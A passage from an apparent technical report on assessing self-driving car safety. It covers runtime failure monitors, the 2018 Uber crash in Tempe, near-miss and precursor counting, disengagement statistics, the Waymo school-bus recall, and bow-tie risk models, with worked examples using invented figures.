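Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) had already addressed that problem in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*. Their detector monitors the component that forecasts where other road users will go. Suppose it forecasts that a car in the next lane will go straight on. An error of the same size matters if the car turns into the taxi's lane but not if it turns away, because then nobody is in danger.

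To tell these apart, the detector uses the planner's *cost*, a number that rises as a situation gets worse, for instance because another car comes close. The forecasting component supplies a sample of possible futures, and the planner calculates a cost for each. When the forecast moment arrives, the detector compares the actual cost with the sampled ones and raises an alarm if it is higher than nearly all of them. A wrong forecast doesn't trigger the alarm if it leaves the taxi no worse off. The comparison takes less than 0.1 milliseconds because the samples and their costs are already calculated for planning.

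The method guarantees a limit on the probability of a false alarm. If an anomaly is an actual cost in the worst 5 percent of what the forecast implied, and the detector raises an alarm only when the actual cost exceeds all of 59 samples, that probability is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent. The bounds on false alarms and misses always add up to 100 percent, so the bound on misses is about 95 percent, which is too high to be useful.

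For their main test, Farid and colleagues reviewed 2,568 stretches of driving by eye and marked those in which a forecasting error mattered. They then picked the best threshold for each monitor.

| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Farid and colleagues' detector | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Time to collision | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Assuming the other road user tries to collide | 23.7% | 7.2% |
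| Actual path was unlikely under the forecast | 45.9% | 24.5% |

The last row shows the results for a monitor that reacts to every surprising movement. Even in the best row, about five in seven alarms would be false. Only 3.5 percent of the stretches, about 90, contained an error that mattered. The detector missed 7.9 percent of these and caught about 83, but it also raised false alarms on 8.4 percent of the other 2,478 stretches, or about 208. When Farid and colleagues set the threshold from the guarantee alone, without using the labelled data, false alarms fell to 3.4 percent but misses rose to 28.8 percent.

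The detector also depends on the car's sensors, because a pedestrian they miss adds nothing to the cost. And it can raise an alarm only after the actual cost has risen, which leaves less time to respond.

### Recent monitors, and how early they warn

Lin and colleagues try to warn of harm earlier by forecasting the harm itself. Their monitor predicts a car's next five positions and calculates how close the car will come to an obstacle. It subtracts the required clearance and a margin for error from that distance, and raises an alarm if the result is negative. The margin is based on the monitor's recent mistakes. It grows after forecasts that were too optimistic and shrinks when forecasts turn out well. The monitor also saves the cases it got badly wrong, and Lin and colleagues retrain the forecaster on them.

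They tested it on two simulated cars in conditions unlike the training data. A small car drove through corridors with five of its 21 lidar beams missing. A race car that had trained with one other vehicle shared the track with up to five.

| Car and monitor | Collisions missed | Share of alarms that were false | Average warning, in steps (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor car, forecast only | 52% | 0% | 2.9 |
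| Corridor car, with error margin | 44% | 8% | 3.1 |
| Corridor car, with margin and retraining | 6% | 24% | 4.8 |
| Race car, forecast only | 18% | 29% | 4.2 |
| Race car, with error margin | 3% | 46% | 4.9 |
| Race car, with margin and retraining | 2% | 41% | 4.9 |

Few monitors miss so few hazards while warning nearly as early as the design allows, but those that do raise more false alarms. The tests also gave the monitor exact positions for the car and every obstacle, which no real vehicle has. The monitor mathematically guarantees that the margin will be large enough about 90 percent of the time in the long run. The times when it is too small can cluster where driving is hardest, and Lin and colleagues saw safety drop at places such as sharp corners.

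*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) contains the most demanding test of lead time. Its controller replans 20 times a second, looking for the best path that stays outside a safety zone around each obstacle. The calculation also shows how much better the plan could be if each zone were slightly smaller. The paper adds up these figures over the obstacles and the next second or so, and uses the sum as an alarm signal. The sum measures how much avoiding the obstacles constrains the controller. At the same distance from an obstacle, it is zero for a stationary car and high for one approaching fast.

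They compared this signal with 15 detectors based on distance, time to collision and required braking. They first tuned every threshold on separate scenarios so that it raised an alarm in at most 10 percent of the harmless ones. Then they simulated 2,000 new scenarios in which a half-metre model car met six crossing vehicles. In 309 of them, the car had a crash that braking could have prevented. An alarm counted as timely only if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment when braking would still have worked. The 15 detectors together gave a timely alarm in 47 percent of these crashes, the effort signal in 69 percent, and all of them combined in 75 percent.

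The quarter of crashes that were not caught in time, 78 in all, did set off an alarm, but typically 0.05 seconds after the deadline. An evaluation that counted any alarm before the crash would have recorded no misses. Chahine and colleagues also reran the 85 crashes that only the effort signal had caught in time, braking fully at the alarm, and avoided 82. They haven't yet tried braking at moments without an alarm, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the timing. The distance-based detectors do better when more than about half a second of warning is required, because they pick up threats visible from far away. Both kinds of detector require the positions of the obstacles.

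Alarms in up to a tenth of harmless scenarios would be far too many for a taxi that passes hundreds of crossing vehicles a day. *BATON* (2026) applies a stricter limit, one false alarm per hour, to recordings of ordinary driving. Its models try to predict, up to three seconds ahead, when control will pass between the driver and the car's automation. At best, they caught about 28 percent of these handovers in one version of the task, 7 percent in another and 2 percent in a third. A handover isn't necessarily a hazard, so these figures can't be compared with those for collisions, but they give some idea of how much detection can decline when false alarms are kept to a rate passengers might tolerate.

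Looking further ahead gives a checker more time to react but usually makes its forecast less reliable. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) varied how many steps ahead a checker looks. With one or two steps, it reacted too late. On trips without faults, it wrongly rejected 1 percent of sound plans at one step, 8 percent at four, 11 percent at six, and 2 percent at eight. The drop at eight steps may be chance, since the mission results are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trips per setting.

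*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests a failure monitor for robot models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The monitor keeps learning after release. In simulation, it raised false alarms in 8 to 9 percent of successful attempts, but in 19 to 37 percent when several conditions changed at once. On one set of tasks, it gave an early alarm in 48 percent of failed attempts, compared with 39 percent for a version that had stopped learning. An alarm counted as early if it came before the shortest time in which the robot had ever completed the task, but that may still be too late to rescue the attempt. The trials on real robots included only five runs for setting the threshold, too few to measure a false-alarm rate.

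The same difficulty affects the labels that engineers use to train monitors. *EvoEye* (2026) labels a driving scene unsafe if a collision follows within a fixed number of seconds, and acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee enough time to intervene. Two seconds is plenty at walking pace but may be too little on a freeway. A deadline based on braking, like the one Chahine and colleagues use, varies with speed.

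### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at close to the 45 mph limit with one person on board to supervise. The NTSB used the recorded data to reconstruct what the car's software did.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
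|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
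| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object while she steadily crossed the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was supposed to give the software time to check the hazard or the supervisor time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. She had been streaming a television show and looked up about a second before impact. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gently. Uber had limited automatic braking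 to 7 metres per second squared and did not allow the software to brake at that limit just to soften a collision it couldn't avoid. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The formula for the minimum safe distance shows how much time was lost. At 44.6 mph, with Uber's braking limit and the same illustrative delay and buffer as before, the car needed about 35 metres to stop. It was that far away about 1.8 seconds before impact, so the software had nearly four seconds after the first detection in which to work out where she was going. By the time it recognised the emergency, only about 22 metres were left. Braking at once would still have reduced the impact speed to about 27 mph. (Uber also limited how abruptly the brakes could come on, which this calculation ignores. With that limit, the car would have had to start braking sooner.)

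A monitor could have used the changing classifications to detect the hazard. If the software classifies an object in the road as a vehicle, then as unknown, then as a bicycle, that is a sign that it can't reliably identify the object. Slowing down gently in response does little harm if there turns out to be no hazard. How often such a monitor would slow the car unnecessarily would depend on how often classifications change in ordinary driving.

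The car also had an independent checker, Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the variations the car would have missed her, mostly because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and in the other three it would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the true chance of missing her may have been lower.

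After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limit allows even when it can't avoid a collision. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). But Uber's engineers made the changes knowing how this crash had happened, and the result doesn't show how often the new version brakes when nothing is there.

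## Count near misses and other early signs

The crash in Tempe taught Uber's engineers a great deal about one event, but a single event can't give a rate. Crashes are too rare for most of the rates an assessor wants, so assessors also count *near misses*, events that came close to an accident but caused no harm. An example is a taxi that slides through a red light and meets nobody. The calculation is

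accident rate = rate of dangerous events × share of them that end in harm

Dangerous events are more common than accidents, so an assessor can estimate their rate more precisely. To turn that rate into an accident rate, the assessor multiplies it by the share of dangerous events that become accidents, which has to come from another source. The method works only if someone has measured that share well and it is the same for the fleet being assessed as it was where they measured it.

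### What nine harmless events add to three crashes

The invented taxi fleet had three injury crashes in half a million miles of rain, which gave a 95 percent interval of 1.2 to 17.5 per million miles. Suppose its logs contain 12 events in rain in which the driving function and the fallback both failed. Three of these were the injury crashes, and in the other nine nobody was in the way. A count of 12 is compatible with an expected number between 6.2 and 21.0. Suppose also that a much larger record from another city shows that one in four such events injures someone. The ends of the interval for the injury rate are then

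6.2 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 3.1 and 21.0 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 10.5 injury crashes per million miles.

The best estimate is still 6, but the whole interval now lies above the company's limit of 2, which could not be established from three crashes alone.

All of the improvement comes from the other city's record. If the assessor estimated the share of events that cause injury from the fleet's own 12 events, the nine harmless ones would add nothing, because 12 × 3/12 is 3 again. Three injuries in 12 events are consistent with a share anywhere from about 5 to 57 percent. A record of 200 events elsewhere with 50 injuries would narrow this range to between 19 and 32 percent, and the remaining uncertainty in the share would widen the interval for the injury rate only slightly.

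The next table shows what the fleet's 12 events would imply if the true share were different.

| True share ending in injury | Injury crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 1.2 to 4.2 |
| 25% | 6.0 | 3.1 to 10.5 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 6.2 to 21.0 |

An assessor who assumed that 25 percent of events cause an injury, when the true share was 10 percent, would be confident that the fleet had broken its limit even though the evidence left that open. The assessor would be unlikely to discover the mistake from the fleet's own record. Three or more of the 12 events would cause an injury 11 percent of the time if the true share were 10 percent, and three or fewer would do so 7 percent of the time if it were 50 percent.

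The share of events that lead to injury can also change while the fleet is running. Suppose an update prevents slow skids near the kerb, which never hurt anyone. The count of events falls from 12 to 6, but the number of injuries stays at three. An assessor who still multiplies the count by a quarter will wrongly report that the risk of injury has halved. To limit this problem, the assessor can count only events very close to harm, since fewer things can intervene before an injury. But such events are rarer, so the count is less precise.

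### Scoring each event in nuclear power

The nuclear industry has used near misses for decades because it has so few accidents to count. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at about 9 percent power, and they found the open valve in time. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence melted part of the core at Three Mile Island, where the reactor was near full power.

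The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began its accident sequence precursor programme in 1979. Its analysts give each event its own probability of going on to damage the reactor core, rather than applying one share to all events. Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. The analyst treats both facts as certain, because they happened, and uses a risk model of the plant to estimate the probability of whatever else could have gone wrong. If, to use invented figures, the second generator fails to start 3 times in 100, and the staff then fail to restore power in time in 1 case out of 10, the event's probability of core damage is 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003. For a fault that inspectors find before anything has triggered it, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over the time it was present.

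The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts an event as a precursor if the chance of it leading to core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if the chance is at least one in a thousand. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's head, leaving only the thin inner lining. The commission estimated the chance of core damage from the plant's condition at about 6 in a thousand.

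An assessor could score the taxi events in the same way. One way is to replay each recorded scene with small changes in timing, as Volvo did after the Tempe crash, and use the share of replays that end in injury as the score. A slide past a school gate would score much higher than one through an empty junction. The scores for all 12 events then add up to an estimate of the expected injuries. The assessor must score the three crashes too, based on the risk before the outcome was known. If every event scored 0.25, the sum would be 3. Counting each crash as a full injury would instead give 3 + 9 × 0.25 = 5.25, which exaggerates the danger.

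Scoring each event separately can account for a change in the mix of events, which a single share can't. But the scores are only as accurate as the model used to produce them. A reactor analyst has a detailed model of the plant's pumps, valves and generators, whereas a replay of a street scene depends on guesses about what pedestrians and other drivers would have done. The experts who scored Autosub3's faults had no detailed model, and they disagreed widely.

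### Traffic conflicts and the step from near misses to crashes

Traffic engineers measure how close two road users came to colliding. Besides time to collision, they use *post-encroachment time*, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. If a taxi reaches the middle of a junction 0.8 seconds after a cyclist leaves it, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. A value of zero means a crash. Engineers call an encounter with a time below a chosen limit a *traffic conflict*.

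*Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate floods higher than any on record, offers a way to do without a known share. It describes how quickly events thin out as they become more extreme, and engineers extend that pattern to the point of collision. For encounters closer than a limit u, the probability that one of them is a crash is approximately

P = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

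where σ describes how widely the encounters spread below the limit, and ξ describes how fast the most extreme ones die away. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−u/σ).

Suppose the invented fleet records 200 encounters closer than 2 seconds, and σ comes out at 0.4 seconds.

| ξ | Chance that a close encounter is a crash | Crashes expected in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.7% | 1.3 |
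| 0.1 | 1.7% | 3.5 |

With 200 encounters, the typical error in ξ is about 0.07, so the data are barely enough to distinguish these rows, even though the last predicts almost 18 times as many crashes as the first. The number of encounters that came very close to zero matters more than the total number of close encounters, because they determine ξ.

Songchitruksa and Tarko tested the approach against real crashes in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006). They measured post-encroachment times at 12 junctions with traffic lights and used them to estimate how many right-angle collisions to expect at each. At seven of the 12, the estimate fell within the 95 percent interval based on the junction's actual crash count. This is encouraging for a method that used no crash data, but accurate estimates would have done so at about 11. The intervals are also wide where crashes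 are few, which makes the test easier to pass. The estimates varied a lot because the observation periods were short.

The method assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible for two drivers who misjudge a gap at a junction, but less so for automated cars, which in most close encounters have seen the other road user and are already braking. A curve fitted to these well-handled encounters would be of little use for predicting failures like the one in Tempe, where the software recognised the emergency too late. An assessor should therefore fit late-recognition events separately, if there are enough of them.

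### Indicators that test one claim at a time

A company can also use early signs without estimating how many crashes they would lead to. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for safety performance indicators, each tied to a claim in the safety case. In the scheme Denney and Pai use, an indicator consists of a quantity to measure, a threshold, and the exposure over which to count it. For the invented fleet, one claim might be that the fallback stops the taxi safely when the driving function fails in rain. The indicator could set a limit of one failed stop in 200 attempts. If the fallback fails five times in 200 attempts, the claim is in serious doubt even if every road was empty, and the company doesn't need to know what share of failed stops would hurt someone.

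Counting early signs is quicker than waiting for crashes, but how useful an indicator is depends on its threshold. Selva Kumar (2024), in *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, built indicators based on the principles of UL 4600 and tested them on two driving programs in a simulator. The indicators covered the car's estimate of its own position, its detection of objects, its planned path and its general behaviour. Combinations of indicators identified hazards such as following another car too closely, but they also raised false alarms and missed some hazards. Selva Kumar concluded that the thresholds needed to be tuned to the particular system.

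### Practical drift on the runway

Indicators are particularly useful against practical drift, the gradual loosening of safety limits. Denney and Pai give an example, with invented numbers, for their self-steering aircraft. A neural network uses camera images to find the centre line. If the line is hidden, a protective function should disengage the network before the aircraft strays too far. This function is a *barrier*, meaning anything that can stop a hazard from becoming an accident. The barrier failed in 8 of 32 flight tests, so the starting estimate of its reliability is 75 percent. The indicator's limit is at most two failures in 10 taxi operations.

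The operator then lets the network stay in control for longer. In the next 10 operations, the barrier fails four times by the original standard. Denney and Pai insist on measuring against that standard even though the operator has relaxed it in practice. Under the relaxed rule, some of those late disengagements would count as successes, and the data would not show the drift.

They update the barrier's reliability with a Beta distribution, as Popov does for accident risks, and get (24 + 6) / (32 + 10), or 71 percent. Then they recalculate the chance that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway. In a further step, the operator also delays emergency braking.

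| Stage | Chance of leaving the runway, per operation | Compared with the approved level |
|---|---|---|
| As approved | 1.6 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Network disengages later | 2.4 in 100,000 | 1.49 |
| Emergency braking also starts later | 24 in 100,000 | 15 |

After the first change, the risk stays in the aviation scheme's "low" category, so a review of categories alone would find no difference, whereas the ratio of 1.49 gives an earlier sign. After the second change, the risk exceeds the target, even if no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai suggest tracking the ratio over time and treating a steady upward slope as evidence of drift.

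The example shows how to keep the count, but 10 attempts are too few to reliably detect a change in risk. If the barrier still worked three times in four, it would fail more than twice in 47 percent of such batches, and the indicator would raise a false alarm each time. It would fail four or more times in 22 percent of them. An operator would need a longer exposure, or several bad batches in a row, before concluding that the risk had risen.

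The calculation also treats the six uneventful operations as successes for the barrier. But Denney and Pai estimate how often the line is hidden by assuming that it was hidden only in the four operations where the barrier failed. If so, the barrier was needed only four times and failed each time, and its estimated reliability falls to 24/36, or 67 percent. A barrier's exposure is the number of times the system needed it. The taxi needs its fallback when the driving function fails, and those failures are much harder to count than miles.

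### Why falling disengagement counts don't show safety

The early sign with the longest public record is the *disengagement*, which occurs when a test car's automation hands control to the person on board or that person takes it. California has published disengagement counts since the mid-2010s. In *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) use the disengagement rate as a stand-in for reliability. They used two years of the California data, mainly Waymo's, to plan road tests that a group of cars would pass if it had no more than a set number of disengagements.

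Zhao and colleagues had argued against using the counts in this way. Many disengagements are near misses and worth studying one by one, but the count depends on the supervisor as well as the car. A nervous supervisor takes over when there is no danger, while an inattentive one misses real danger, which never enters the log if no accident follows.

Better software can make the second problem worse, because people pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails. Here is an invented example, for a million miles of test driving:

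| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations | 100 | 50 |
| Share in which the supervisor takes over | 90% | 60% |
| Disengagements | 90 | 30 |
| Dangerous situations nobody dealt with | 10 | 20 |

Disengagements fall by two thirds while unhandled dangers double. The crash in Tempe shows that supervisors' attention can decline in practice. A company can also lower its disengagement count by telling supervisors to intervene less, so a regulator who rewarded low counts would encourage a dangerous practice.

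Zhao and colleagues' other objection applies even to a perfect count. A downward trend over many updates doesn't mean every update was an improvement. The version on the road is the latest one, and a forecast based on earlier versions can't reflect a fault introduced by the latest update until that fault starts to cause failures. Zhao and colleagues still find such forecasts useful for planning how much testing to do. If logs of dangerous situations were cleaner and past forecasts had proved accurate, a forecast might also supply the prior belief for conservative Bayesian inference.

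### Waymo and the school buses

An update of this kind reached Waymo's fleet in 2025. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars also had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and the two rules began to conflict in a new way. Some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove past it. Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September.

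Nothing had broken when Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses, so a monitor for faulty sensors or unfamiliar images would have had nothing to detect. Waymo reported that its field monitoring picked up the first known case, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then went on. Outsiders found many of the others. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of a media report about a car in Atlanta that had driven around a bus while children were getting off. NHTSA reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done this before.

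The news from Atlanta prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from its buses' stop-arm cameras. By 24 November the district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars passing its school buses. Bus drivers had not reported any of the violations, the district's assistant police chief told reporters (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). In one case a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). On 24 November NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

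Waymo's engineers had found the cause in October while looking into a rise in such events. The company installed a fix on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and knew of no collisions.

The violations continued, and the Austin district had counted 24 by the middle of January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later cases. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. On the bus's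 camera, this looked the same as the previous autumn's violations, but the car had moved because of a person's wrong answer, which a fix for the blocking rule would not necessarily have prevented. An assessor who counts only violations can't tell whether the fix failed or the new violations had a different cause.

The recall query that NHTSA opened on 6 November 2026 is also meant to identify what caused the later incidents. In its summary, the agency gives no numbers and says only that most of the incidents came after the fix. That could be true even if the weekly rate had halved, because the faulty release was in wide use for about nine school weeks before the fix was complete, and roughly 35 school weeks followed before the query opened. If the rate had stayed the same, about four fifths of the incidents would have come after the fix. If it had halved after the fix, about two thirds would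 have.

*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. At the previous autumn's rate of 12 citations in about seven weeks, it would have received more than 30 in the school weeks since then. If cameras and police were watching as closely as before, the lack of citations is stronger evidence that Waymo improved than NHTSA's "most" is that it failed. Both could still be accurate, since the later incidents could have occurred mainly between November and March.

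To compare the rates before and after the fix, an assessor still needs the number of school buses the cars encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number in a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), and also asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident. The second answer would show how many violations Waymo's own monitoring caught and how many it learned of from other people's cameras.

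A rate per encounter would also allow a comparison with human drivers. Waymo's chief safety officer is confident that its cars are safer than people around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The company may be right, since five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January. But neither comparison would measure the risk to children. If none of the Austin district's 24 violations led to a collision, the long-run share that would lead to one could still be anywhere from close to zero to 12 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

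## Combine the accident record with current alarms

The invented taxi fleet has 6 injury crashes per million miles in rain. This figure is an average over all its rainy driving, so it is the same for a taxi with clean sensors and one with spray on its camera. A monitor can detect the spray, but its alarm doesn't give an accident rate. To estimate the rate when the alarm is on, an assessor needs a model of how hazards become accidents and how much the spray weakens whatever normally prevents accidents.

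### The bow-tie diagram

Safety engineers often draw such a model as a *bow-tie diagram*. The left side shows threats, which are events that can lead to a loss of control. The knot in the middle is the loss of control itself, which engineers call the top event, and the right side shows its consequences. Barriers sit on the lines between them. Those on the left prevent the loss of control, and those on the right keep it from causing harm. Hartsell and colleagues' diagram for their simulated car covers a single hazard, an obstruction in the road.

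| Part of the diagram | In the simulated car |
|---|---|
| Threats | A pedestrian crosses the road, or another vehicle is in the car's path |
| Barrier before the loss of control | A neural network that drives using camera images |
| Loss of control | The car approaches the obstruction at an unsafe speed |
| Barrier after the loss of control | Automatic emergency braking, which uses radar |
| Consequence | Collision |

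Engineers mostly use such diagrams as drawings, and when they add probabilities, these usually come from experts and stay fixed. In ReSonAte, the probabilities depend on the current state of the car and its surroundings. The state, s, consists of the faults present, the environmental conditions and the outputs of the monitors. For the diagram above, the expected number of collisions per minute is

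R(C | s) = [R(T₁ | s) × (1 − P(B₁ | s)) + R(T₂ | s) × (1 − P(B₂ | s))] × (1 − P(B₃ | s))

where R(T₁ | s) and R(T₂ | s) are the rates at which pedestrians and vehicles get in the way, and each P(B | s) is the probability that a barrier works in that state. B₁ and B₂ are the neural network's handling of pedestrians and of vehicles, and B₃ is the emergency braking.

Suppose an average of 0.5 pedestrians and 1.5 vehicles get in the car's way each minute, the network fails one time in ten, and the emergency braking fails one time in five. The collision rate is (0.05 + 0.15) × 0.2 = 0.04 per minute. If heavier rain makes the braking fail two times in five, the rate doubles to 0.08, even though nothing has hit the car and no part of it has broken.

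### A taxi with a degraded sensor

The same calculation works for the invented fleet in rain. Here a hazard is a person or vehicle in the taxi's path, and the fallback brakes the taxi when the driving function fails to respond.

| | Sensors working | Sensors degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rainy miles | 98% | 2% |
| Hazards per million miles | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Driving function fails | 1% | 5% |
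| Fallback then fails too | 10% | 22% |
| The double failure injures someone | 25% | 25% |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 5 | 55 |

The last row is the product of the four rows above it. Weighting the two rates by their shares of the miles gives 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 55 = 6.0, which matches the accident record.

Now suppose that the taxi carries a monitor for degraded sensors. It raises an alarm on 90 percent of the miles with degraded sensors and, falsely, on 5 percent of those with working ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the sensors are degraded when there is an alarm is

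(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.27

and the expected rate is 0.73 × 5 + 0.27 × 55, or 18.4 injury crashes per million miles before rounding. When there is no alarm, the probability of degraded sensors falls to 0.2 percent and the rate to 5.1. The accident record supplies the average of 6.0, and the alarm shows which side of that average the taxi is on.

The estimate during an alarm is far below 55 because the sensors are working in nearly three out of four alarms. The estimate also depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. It would be 37 at a rate of 1 percent and 9 at 20 percent. A second alarm from an equally good, independent monitor would raise the estimate from 18.4 to 48. A repeat alarm from the same monitor a tenth of a second later might add almost nothing, because whatever caused a false alarm the first time is probably still there.

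### When one fault weakens both barriers

It is tempting to shorten the calculation by using average failure rates. Over all rainy miles, the driving function fails at 1.08 percent of hazards, and the fallback would fail at 10.24 percent of them. Multiplying these averages gives

20,000 × 0.0108 × 0.1024 × 0.25 = 5.5

injury crashes per million miles, which is too low. Degraded sensors make both barriers more likely to fail, so the fallback tends to fail in just the situations where the taxi needs it. Sensors are degraded on 2 percent of rainy miles but in 9 percent of the cases where the driving function has failed, and in those cases the fallback fails 11.1 percent of the time.

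The error is larger during an alarm, when the driving function fails at 2.1 percent of hazards and the fallback at 13.2 percent. Multiplying these rates as if the failures were independent implies 13.7 injury crashes per million miles, a quarter below the correct 18.4. The two barriers' failures remain linked because an imperfect alarm leaves it uncertain whether the sensors are degraded.

Hartsell and colleagues assume that barriers have no common causes of failure once the state is known. This is reasonable for their car, where the network uses cameras and the emergency braking uses radar. However, their general formula for an uncertain state averages the barriers after the loss of control separately from those before it. This would give 5.5 for the invented fleet. Calculating the injury rate in each possible state and then averaging the rates avoids this problem.

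The failure of redundant parts can also share a cause with the harm. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example in which the car's ability to track other vehicles and the injury from a collision depend on each other, which raises the overall risk. In the invented taxi, a degraded sensor might delay braking, so the collision would happen at a higher speed. The share of double failures that injure someone would then be above 25 percent in the right-hand column of the table.

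### Getting the probabilities from simulation

A fleet may take years to record enough failures of each barrier in each state. Hartsell and colleagues measured such failures in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. To study how well the neural network slows down for other vehicles, they generated 300 scenarios with varied weather and faults. In each scenario, the only threat was a slow or stopped vehicle that appeared once. They counted a barrier failure in each scenario where the car approached that vehicle at an unsafe speed.

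The result depends on seven readings: a blur detector and a blocked-view detector on each of three cameras, and the output of a monitor for unfamiliar images. The six detectors alone, each with a yes or no reading, have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, so 300 scenarios would provide fewer than five for each. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of each reading separately. If k of the n scenarios with a given reading ended in failure, they put the probability of failure at

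(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which keeps the estimate above zero when there have been no failures. After 40 scenarios without a failure, it gives 1/42, or 2.4 percent. For the unfamiliar-image monitor, whose output can take any value, they fitted an S-shaped curve.

They then multiplied the seven effects together. Suppose a barrier works 60 percent of the time overall, 40 percent when the image is blurred and 30 percent when something blocks part of the view. When both happen, the method gives 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 20 percent. This needs much less data, but it can't show that two faults are worse together than their separate effects suggest. The formula can also produce impossible values. If the barrier works 80 percent of the time without blur and 80 percent without a blockage, it gives 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 107 percent when neither is present. Engineers should run at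 least some scenarios with the most important combinations of faults.

The study also reused the network's results for vehicles as its results for pedestrians, because the network had seemed about equally good at recognising both in simulation. That shortcut would need checking before anyone used it on a real street.

### How well ReSonAte predicted simulated collisions

To test the estimates, Hartsell and colleagues generated 46 new scenes with different weather, blurred or blocked cameras and unusually bright images. Over 608 runs, they compared the estimated collision rate with the number of collisions. They measured the fit by the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to what happened, where a value closer to zero is better.

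| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Fixed rate of 0.829 collisions per minute | −740.7 |
| ReSonAte's changing rate | −709.8 |

The paper calls the difference of 30.9 a likelihood ratio, but it is a difference between logarithms. The ratio is e^30.9, or about 26 trillion, so there is little doubt that ReSonAte's estimates fitted these runs better. The improvement per run was modest, since ReSonAte gave the typical outcome a probability only about 5 percent higher than the fixed rate did. The fixed rate had the advantage of being calculated from the results of the same runs, but it is still a weak baseline. A table with one rate for each kind of weather would have been a harder test and shown how much the monitors added.

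ReSonAte's estimates rose and fell with the observed number of collisions, but they tended to be too high above one collision per minute. That error is fairly harmless, because a car at that much risk should stop anyway. A more serious limitation is that collisions were so common in the simulation. At 25 miles per hour, 0.83 collisions per minute is about two per mile, more than a million times the rate that Teoh and colleagues found for police-reportable crashes of driverless Waymo cars. The test therefore doesn't show whether the estimates are accurate at the crash rates of real taxis, which are a few per million miles.

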